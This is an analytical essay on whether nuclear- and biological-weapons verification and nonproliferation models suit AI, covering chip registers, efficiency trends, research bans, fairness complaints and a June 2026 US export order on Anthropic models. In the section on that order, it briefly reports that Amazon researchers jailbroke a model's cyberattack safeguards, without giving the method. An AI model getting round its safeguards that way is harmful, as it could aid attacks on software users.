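At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders discussed the use of AI in war. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It covers how armed forces use AI and would not limit what either country builds.

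The chip restrictions come closer to nonproliferation than anything the two leaders agreed to. They resemble what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but they target the other leading power rather than a terrorist group. They conflict with Scher and colleagues' plan, which would give China the same access to monitored chips and the same say over the rules as any other member.

At a summit in Barbados four days after the Shenzhen meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. He said the purpose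 was not to stop innovation.

Guterres's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the framework would be a structure to help countries build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported Gill as saying that 32 states and the European Commission now backed the Norwegian and Finnish statement. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, nearly eleven months before the deadline he set.

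## Could inspectors tell whether a limit on knowledge was being kept?

For some years to come, inspectors could probably tell whether a state was training a very large AI model, because that takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but not whether someone had copied a file or thought of a better method. The draft AI treaties therefore rely heavily on counting chips, which becomes less useful each time researchers find a way to train a model with fewer of them. In biology there is nothing comparable to count, and governments gave up on checks in 2001 after ten years of studying and negotiating them.

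### The copying objection

Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, and a state that gives some away has less left. Knowledge is very easy to copy, whoever shares it still has it, and nobody can confiscate it from a person who has learned it. Critics of nuclear-style rules for AI have raised versions of this objection since at least 2023.

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI. The materials in a nuclear weapon have measurable signatures, so routine inspections can detect tiny traces and expose secret work, but AI is mostly software and leaves no such traces. They suggest a body more like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would oversee the release of AI products in stages. Such a body would cover companies that sell AI products, but it would not detect a government that was hiding an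 AI system.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that an inspector with full access to an AI model might still be unable to tell whether its owner was breaking a rule. A nuclear power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so either activity is a warning sign. (They go too far in saying that neither has any peaceful purpose, since France extracts plutonium to make fuel for its power stations.) AI has no equivalent sign, because the same model could help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve toxin. There would also be many owners to watch. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, and governments built two.

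AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that export controls work like a cartel, which is effective only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips meet it only partly, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced ones to China, and Chinese companies may in time make their own. The commentary also notes that even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. This makes an inspector's job harder, because wherever a treaty sets the limit, a model just over it will look much like one just under it.

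In September 2026, Foreign Affairs published an essay on the limits of the nuclear comparison. According to the Russian version on Minval.az, it argued that states can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. It also argued that people remember the nuclear regime too fondly, since it could do little to stop determined states that could withstand outside pressure. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, reporting on the same essay, wrote that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) warned in the same month that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy.

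The objection rules out verifying who holds explicit knowledge. Nuclear inspectors have never attempted that and guard the material instead. The objection is weaker against limits on creating knowledge when that requires large equipment. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, because only a few countries make the necessary chips, but they think control largely ends once a developer has released a model. So the critics and the treaty writers mostly disagree about how well, and for how long, controlling a physical input can substitute for controlling the knowledge.

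Hatz answers the critics with a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The central finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not alike. It provides a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, makes radical proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings, such as nuclear policies that would fail for AI. Several of the researchers turned to hardware because they had concluded that software was too hard to inspect. Baker, one of the more hopeful, argued in 2023 that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour governing computing power, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

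Hatz gives a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to expect a nuclear-style treaty to work. The sample also favors people who find the comparison useful. Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, and people who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write such works.

### Counting chips instead of ideas

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, mainly because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine critical to producing those processors. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. The main exception is China's own supply chain, which is growing.

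Their draft treaty would apply something like nuclear bookkeeping to these chips. Each state would give an international technical body a register of its large clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and keep them.

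If a nuclear inspector finds all the plutonium in place, most of the job is done. An inspector who finds every chip in place has learned only where the chips are, because the same hardware can answer customers' questions or train a banned model. The draft therefore adds checks on use:

- Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras could watch the site, while instruments measured power, heat and network traffic.
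- Operators could have to declare what each job was, and the technical body could have the job run again to see whether the declaration was true.
- The technical body could limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training, by the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

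Inspectors would also have to find undeclared sites. The draft uses as its unit the H100, an Nvidia chip that draws about 700 watts at full load. A hundred thousand of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a fair-sized town, and Scher and colleagues consider sites of that size hard to hide. Sixteen, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, need about 11 kilowatts, about as much as a handful of electric kettles. To find smaller sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and intelligence.

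When Scher and colleagues wrote, they thought it would take two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use even if a capable state tried to tamper with them. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site. The draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence sites. Governments might refuse to sign without that concession, but a government that meant to cheat would probably choose such a site.

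It is also much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring how models are used would become harder, and might become impossible, the longer models improved before a treaty took effect.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that governments can constrain the development and deployment of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their claim is most plausible for the large companies that now do this work, because their data centres, payrolls and customers are known. It is less plausible for a secret state project, which a treaty would also have to cover.

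### How much doubt would governments accept?

No inspection system catches everything, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks in early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers were political judgements rather than seismologists' calculations, made knowing that inspectors might also spy. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

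Daley expects a worse version of this trade-off for AI. Records detailed enough to prove that a data centre did not train a banned model may also reveal how its owner trains permitted ones. Better software for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also let inspectors infer more secrets. If governments shared less to protect themselves, some doubt would remain, and domestic opponents of the treaty could use that doubt to demand more inspection. A partial remedy would be hardware that uses cryptography to prove how a chip was used without disclosing the details of the training.

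Daley's own test case needs less from inspectors than the draft treaties do. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let each other monitor it, but neither would have to stop. If inspectors missed a violation, the other country would lose some warning. Under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, one missed violation could lead to human extinction, on their view of the danger. The strictest treaty therefore needs the most intrusive inspection, which governments are least likely to allow. Daley adds that inspection cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have no reason to accept even his weaker arrangement.

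### How quickly the count goes out of date

Suppose inspectors did find every cluster of more than 16 chips. They would still have to ask what someone could do with 16.

Scher and colleagues assume that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP, the level at which their ban begins, would fall below their 10^22 FLOP reporting limit after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3).

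The limit on chips would fail sooner. To keep the same level of assurance, governments would have to cut it to a third every year, from 16 H100 equivalents to about 5, then about 2, then 0.6. It would fall below one H100 after two and a half years. Newer chips would not help, because the limit is measured in H100 equivalents and a faster chip counts as more than one.

The threefold rate is uncertain. It comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023, so the figure is a historical average that doesn't cover progress in 2026.

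| Computing needed halves every | 10^24 FLOP falls to 10^22 after | 16 chips fall to one after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 14 months | 7.8 years | 4.7 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the chip limit lasts less than five years. Scher and colleagues point out that AI could shorten that further by taking over part of the research. But the limit could also last longer than the table suggests, because the table assumes that cheats know the best methods. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so a small group would probably lag some way behind. A ban on research would also make the limit last longer, if people obeyed it.

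### Checking the researchers

Governments could check whether people were obeying a research ban partly by reading the code they wanted to run. Scher and colleagues would have the technical body keep a list of approved AI methods. Before any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would check that the code used only those methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Because the list contains only what is allowed, it reveals less than a list of forbidden ideas would, which reduces the attention hazard that Bostrom described. But inspectors would see a new method only when someone tried to use it in a run large enough to report. As methods improved, fewer of the important runs would be that large.

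For everything else, the draft relies on intelligence, interviews with researchers, and rewards or protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to advance the field. That is a small number for an intelligence agency to follow, but enough for ordinary errors to cause problems.

Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 researchers in a field are doing forbidden work, and that a programme of interviews and monitoring flags 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented.

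| | Doing forbidden work | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | about 400 |
| Not flagged | 4 | about 19,580 |

Only about one in 26 of the people the check flags has done anything wrong, although the check sounds accurate. For half of the accusations to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If the check were repeated every year and its errors were independent, an innocent researcher would have about an 18 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in ten years.

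A second check on the people already flagged would help a great deal. If it were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 13 violators and 8 innocent people would remain flagged. It would also wrongly clear 3 violators, so 7 of the original 20 would escape in total. In practice the two checks would probably share some errors, because both might flag a researcher who is secretive by temperament or has stopped publishing to care for a child. A flag could justify a closer look but not punishment, especially under a treaty whose drafters suggest treating the worst offences rather like crimes against humanity.

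Inspectors are more likely to catch violators who work together, since one informant can expose the whole group. As in the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one person acts rises with the size of the group, but here that helps the inspectors. If each member of a secret project has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure within the year is 14 per cent for a group of three and 64 per cent for a group of 20, and a group of 200 is almost certain to be exposed. Whistleblower schemes are therefore most useful if forbidden research needs large teams. They would do little about a few people with ordinary hardware who found a quite different approach to AI, a possibility that Scher and colleagues also take seriously.

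The 5 per cent figure may also be far too optimistic for a state that chooses its staff for loyalty and watches them. The Soviet Union began greatly expanding its secret biological weapons programme in the early 1970s and employed thousands of scientists in it, but no senior scientist defected and described it until Vladimir Pasechnik did in 1989.

### The biological verification talks

Governments have studied whether outsiders could check compliance with a ban in a field where nearly all the equipment and skills also have peaceful uses. In September 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint only. It met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite surveillance, sampling and visual inspection,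 were familiar from other treaties. Others came closer to checking knowledge, including interviews with staff and systematic monitoring of scientific publications.

The experts found that no single measure would be enough. A laboratory might stop publishing for innocent reasons, and a sample might contain an organism that the laboratory was entitled to hold. But they concluded that some measures, especially in combination, could increase confidence that states were complying. The IAEA claims more for its inspections of nuclear material, where an inspector can hope to confirm that a particular quantity is still there.

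A special conference in 1994 accepted the report and created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would have declared their most relevant facilities, received visits to them, and faced investigation if another member accused them of a breach.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the text and said further redrafting would not save it. American officials argued that the protocol would not improve their ability to catch violators, and that visits would put defence and business secrets at risk. The two complaints conflict in the way Daley describes, since inspections thorough enough to catch more violators would also have exposed more secrets. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the meeting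 ended without a result.

The complaint about detection was partly justified. The protocol concentrated on declared facilities, which would not have included a small secret laboratory. Its supporters hoped to make it riskier to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate institute, as the Soviet Union had done, and to give states an agreed way of pursuing a suspicion. They never expected it to find every secret laboratory. Nobody knows how well the visits would have worked, because the protocol never came into force. In December 2022 the convention's members set up a new working group, whose agenda again included compliance and verification.

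## Is it unfair to allow some states knowledge that others are denied?

The biological verification talks of the 1990s were partly a quarrel about fairness. While diplomats argued over inspections, some developing countries complained that richer ones were using export controls to keep biotechnology from them. Critics of the nuclear treaty had been saying similar things since the 1960s. They have four different complaints:

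- Unequal rights: some states may keep what others may not have, and the line between them follows who tested first.
- Broken promises: the states with nuclear weapons undertook to pursue disarmament and have been slow about it.
- Lost development: controls on dual-use technology also keep medicine, energy and industry from poorer countries.
- Unequal voice: the states that already have the technology write the rules.

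Answering one complaint about unfairness may not answer another. A country that has never wanted a bomb may not mind that France has one, but may object strongly when a supplier refuses to sell it a fermenter.

The usual defence is that the arrangement also makes countries without the weapon safer, and that they agreed to it. This answers the complaint about unequal rights fairly well, but the other three less well. The defence is also weaker when applied to knowledge than to bombs.

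### The defence from security and consent

A country that renounces nuclear weapons benefits because its neighbours have renounced them too. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs that could in principle fight a nuclear war. If 25 states had the bomb, the upper end of the range Kennedy warned of in 1963, there would be 300 pairs. Most of these pairs would have no quarrel, but every new arsenal also adds to the risk of accident, theft and false alarm. A country without the bomb therefore has good reason to prefer nine nuclear-armed states to 25.

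A state without the bomb has good reason to prefer few nuclear powers to many, and equally good reason to prefer none. Defenders of the NPT compare it with a world where the bomb spreads freely, while critics compare it with one where nobody has the bomb. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a world without the bomb was ever possible.

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who had worked on nonproliferation in the Carter administration, tried to set out when such an inequality is tolerable in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). In outline, the states with nuclear weapons must keep them only for self-defence, take special care to make their use unlikely, and try to depend on them less over time. On those terms the inequality also serves the states without weapons, which could reasonably accept it. If the states with weapons break those terms, Nye's test no longer justifies their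 privilege, and the other states have grounds to complain.

The other half of the defence is that states consented. Nearly every state chose to join the NPT and remains free to leave it, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty without a vote. Most governments evidently thought the bargain was worthwhile. Their choice was not entirely free, though, since a state that stayed out would have faced the same five arsenals without the benefits of membership. They also consented to terms that included the disarmament article, so their consent does not cover the five keeping their weapons and abandoning that commitment. India, Israel and Pakistan never consented to the treaty.

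### Who came first

The NPT's cutoff date has nothing to do with merit. China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution when the treaty opened for signature, yet it counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb before the cutoff, while India, a democracy, does not because it hadn't. A fixed date does have one advantage, since governments would have had a reason to hurry if the treaty had left the list open to any state that later got the bomb. But this explains only why there had to be a cutoff, not why the five states that met it should benefit permanently.

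The complaint is older than the treaty. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its know-how.

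The plan would have ended in an equal ban, but the Soviet government objected to the order of the steps. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and hand over its uranium and atomic plants to a body in which the Americans could usually count on a majority, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that states first ban the weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

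Soviet leaders had a principle to defend, but they also had their own bomb programme, aided by Klaus Fuchs's documents, and might have refused any plan that stopped it. Still, their objection that the plan would lock in an American lead had merit, and that lead was partly one of knowledge. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American physicists would have known how to make another, while Soviet physicists would never have built one.

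India made the best-known charge of unfairness. After its nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, published *Against Nuclear Apartheid* in the journal Foreign Affairs. He argued that the five recognized nuclear states preached against nuclear weapons while relying on them for their own security, and that the indefinite extension of the NPT had made their privilege permanent. He wrote that India wanted either disarmament by everyone or the same right to security as everyone else.

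The defence from shared security is weak in India's case, because India had lost a war with China in 1962, China had tested a bomb two years later, and India had no guarantee like the one America gave its allies. But any state with a nuclear-armed neighbour could invoke Singh's principle, and Pakistan tested its own weapons later in the same month as India. If every such state acted on the principle, most countries without a bomb would be less safe than they are under the unequal treaty.

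In September 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its rules for India alone. It let its members sell India civil nuclear technology even though India had neither joined the NPT nor given up its weapons. The exception reduced India's grievance but gave a new one to states that had kept to the rules, because India had received much of the benefit of NPT membership without the main obligation.

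### Slow disarmament and the 2026 review conference

The complaint about broken promises is harder to dismiss, because those who make it accept the unequal bargain and want only what was agreed. The nuclear powers can point to large cuts. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 in January 2025, according to the SIPRI figure in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But some of the nine are now adding to their stocks, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. BASIC, a London research group on nuclear policy, points out that this leaves a gap in the progress on disarmament that the five recognized nuclear powers are supposed to show.

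The NPT's review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and lasted four weeks. On the first day, the United States objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. American delegates later called Iran a "prolific treaty violator", and Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to legitimise unlawful attacks on Iranian nuclear sites (AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026)).

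The United Nations recorded that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four versions of a final document. Each attempt to reach agreement weakened the text. Geo News reported that negotiators removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", all mention of North Korea's weapons, and a direct call on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START. IPS (2026), a news agency that covers the developing world, found that the final draft also softened much of the language on the nuclear powers' obligations to other states.

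On 22 May Viet announced that even this text had failed to win consensus, without saying who had blocked it. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributed the failure to the references to Iran that the United States had insisted on. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

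Analysts disagree about whether the failure had much to do with disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the five nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously and the war with Iran. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the failure to deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. That deadlock probably did prevent agreement on the last day, but by then the draft had lost its clearest demand concerning the two largest arsenals, so adopting it would have done little for the states that were complaining.

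On this evidence, the five nuclear-weapon states are not meeting Nye's condition that they rely less on nuclear weapons over time. Experts quoted in L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* warned that some states might start to doubt whether nonproliferation still protects them best. Six months later, Khotcholava found members still divided over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses in *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

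A treaty on knowledge could not even include the same promise, because a state cannot forget a method the way it can dismantle a warhead in front of witnesses. It could promise to stop using the method, but outsiders would struggle to check that. It could instead promise to share the method later, but that would end the inequality by spreading the knowledge the treaty was meant to contain.

### Article X and the Australia Group

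The Biological Weapons Convention gives no state special rights, but its members have argued about fairness for decades. Article III forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons. Article X gives them a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to apply the convention without hampering one another's development. Selling a fermenter or teaching a course in growing bacteria can come under both articles, and under the convention each government decides for itself which matters more.

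Article X began as an incentive for countries that had never considered biological weapons to join a treaty that otherwise offered them only security. The preprint *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of the dispute based partly on interviews with delegates, traces the article's wording to the NPT. Non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, had it strengthened to cover cooperation in developing and applying biology.

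Many of these countries came to see export controls as a breach of the bargain. They objected mainly to the Australia Group, whose members are mostly Western. During the verification talks of the 1990s, most states accepted that export controls helped prevent the spread of biological weapons, but some thought the group applied them unfairly to developing and non-aligned countries. In 1994 China and others called for an end to all restrictions on transfers between members of the convention. Other proposals would have brought export controls under the convention, or set up a body to rule on refused sales. The dispute may have delayed agreement on other subjects, and the members never settled it, because the talks collapsed in 2001.

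China's position would be strong if the convention had inspectors. Exporters could then rely on them to check what customers did, and a member in good standing could fairly ask why it needed to pass a second test. Without inspectors, the exporting government's own judgement is almost the only check. That is a real security argument for letting exporters decide, but the receiving countries have no way to question their judgement.

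Cuba, Iran and Venezuela in particular still argue that American sanctions and embargoes keep medical and biological supplies from them and so violate Article X. The governments they accuse reply that they give a great deal of help and do not restrict legitimate trade. Neither side has good figures. Counts of refused licences leave out customers whom suppliers turned away without applying for one. Governments have not documented their help very well either, and by 2024 only twelve states, the EU and an international partnership against weapons of mass destruction had reported on it, filing 39 reports in total.

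Delegates to the working group that the members set up in 2022 have mostly converged on a body that would arrange cooperation but could not rule on refused sales, though they failed to reach consensus on it in December 2024. Even if they agree, each exporter will still decide for itself whether its own refusals are justified.

China has also taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted a nonbinding Chinese resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses, which urged governments to remove undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. It adopted a second nonbinding resolution a year later. The United States and most of its allies voted against the resolutions, which they saw as an attack on the suppliers' groups.

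China is an awkward advocate for states that are denied knowledge. It is one of the five nuclear-weapon states and a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in December 2023 it banned the export of some know-how for processing rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The complaint that such restrictions are unfair may still be sound, but a government can sincerely object to other countries' restrictions while overlooking its own.

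### Who writes the rules

Countries without the technology have had more say in treaties than in suppliers' groups. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT, but other governments pressed them to include the commitment to disarmament, and non-aligned states shaped Article X. Outsiders have no similar influence over the suppliers' groups, which choose their own members. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on AI would limit even its members' say, since the United States and China could change its rules without the others.

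The columnist Imran Khalid made the complaint about AI in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. He wrote that bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G7 dominate international rule-making while developing countries mostly watch, and that the rule-makers protect their own industries. He also reported that only 32 countries have advanced specialised data centres and that Africa and Latin America together have less than 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity.

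A government can benefit from a rule and still object that nobody consulted it, so shared security is a weak reply to that objection. A better reply is that a rule may achieve very little if the leading states reject it, as the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons shows. That is a good reason to give those states a large say in a treaty on dangerous knowledge, but it does not justify giving them the only say, especially over questions such as whether a refused laboratory had a legitimate purpose.

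### Why knowledge sharpens the complaint

Countries that go without plutonium lose one way of generating electricity, but they have others. People who go without a general method in biology or a capable AI model may lose hundreds of uses that nobody has listed yet. This knowledge also helps people discover more, so those who start with it pull further ahead.

Knowledge is so easy to share that its holder cannot cite scarcity as a reason to withhold it. Only danger can justify withholding it, and outsiders may be unable to judge the danger because the evidence is often part of the secret. Every government knows roughly what an atomic bomb does, but a government told that some method is too dangerous for it to see has to take the word of another government, which may benefit from the refusal.

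Unlike the NPT, a treaty on knowledge could also restrict people who learned something on their own. It might forbid a scientist in Brazil to repeat, or even look for, a result that a scientist in Boston already has. Brazil's parliament would then have to consent to giving up part of its people's freedom to think and experiment, which is much more to ask than giving up a weapon alone.

### The American order of June 2026

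In June 2026 the American government tried to limit the use of particular AI models based on whether people were American citizens. It did this without a treaty, so no other state had agreed to the limit or been promised anything in return.

On 9 June the American company Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that officials learned of it through Amazon's chief executive.

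On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, though its older models stayed available. A rule that discriminated against foreigners therefore also cut off American customers for the next two weeks.

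#### The legal basis

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that the published rules may not restrict. Lawyers at Mayer Brown analysed it in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The letter relied on two powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department may put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under its own regulations, it may require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

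The lawyers found several aspects of the letter unprecedented. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

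*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, notes that the department had fairly often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers, but never on this scale. It contrasts the order with the administration's earlier hands-off approach, under which the department had dropped the rule on model weights the year before. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

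#### Did the order make anyone safer?

The case for the order depends on how much harm the jailbreak could have done. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models already on the market, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how an attacker might exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. But if it is correct, almost everything the order withheld was available to attackers elsewhere.

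The government may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this with it. Such a fear would justify urgent action, but hardly a ban on every foreigner. The order treated a British hospital the same as a hostile intelligence service, and it would have let an American criminal keep access if the company had been able to tell citizens from foreigners.

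#### Reactions abroad

The European Commission responded on the Sunday. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the security problem was shared and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also saw the episode as a sign that Europe needed more technology of its own.

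National politicians were blunter in the reactions collected by Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, who had just resigned as a British defence minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model and that companies and hospitals had been testing it. According to Politico's account in 24 Chasa's *Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, Washington had never before cut Europeans off from a frontier American technology. The order thus gave close allies a reason to stop relying on the United States.

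Dewald van Staden, co-founder of a small AI company in South Africa, found that the 275 software agents he ran for corporate clients had stopped working. He told TechCentral that the order resembled rich countries' hoarding of COVID-19 vaccines. The comparison is partly fair. A vaccine dose given to one country was unavailable to another, whereas Americans lose very little when a South African uses the same model, so scarcity could not excuse the order. But people died for lack of vaccines, while van Staden could use an older model instead. TechCentral's article also warned that shutting out developing countries would push them towards China.

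The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the order, writing that some things mattered more than revenue and ending with "America First. Always" (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). She answered the complaint about unequal rights candidly, but she did not claim that people in other countries gained anything.

#### How access returned

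On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. These partners were American organisations, such as those that run or defend critical infrastructure. The order began to favour Americans in practice only at this point, although access now depended on the organisation rather than the individual's nationality. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners as well.

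The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. The company was still discussing with the government how to extend access to Mythos 5 to other partners, including foreign ones. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic also promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

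All these commitments were to Washington. Foreign users got their access back because an American company and the American government had settled their differences, and foreign governments had no formal part in the settlement. Anthropic objected that the order had not come from a transparent and fair process set out in law. Hoefer worries that a series of such decisions can become a general rule before anyone has debated it in public.

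### Using a model and knowing how to build one

The order withheld the use of a model, not the knowledge of how to make one. Anthropic's customers had never had that knowledge; they sent requests to computers the company controlled and got answers back. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover "mere usage".

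| What a country has | What it can do | What the supplier can take back |
|---|---|---|
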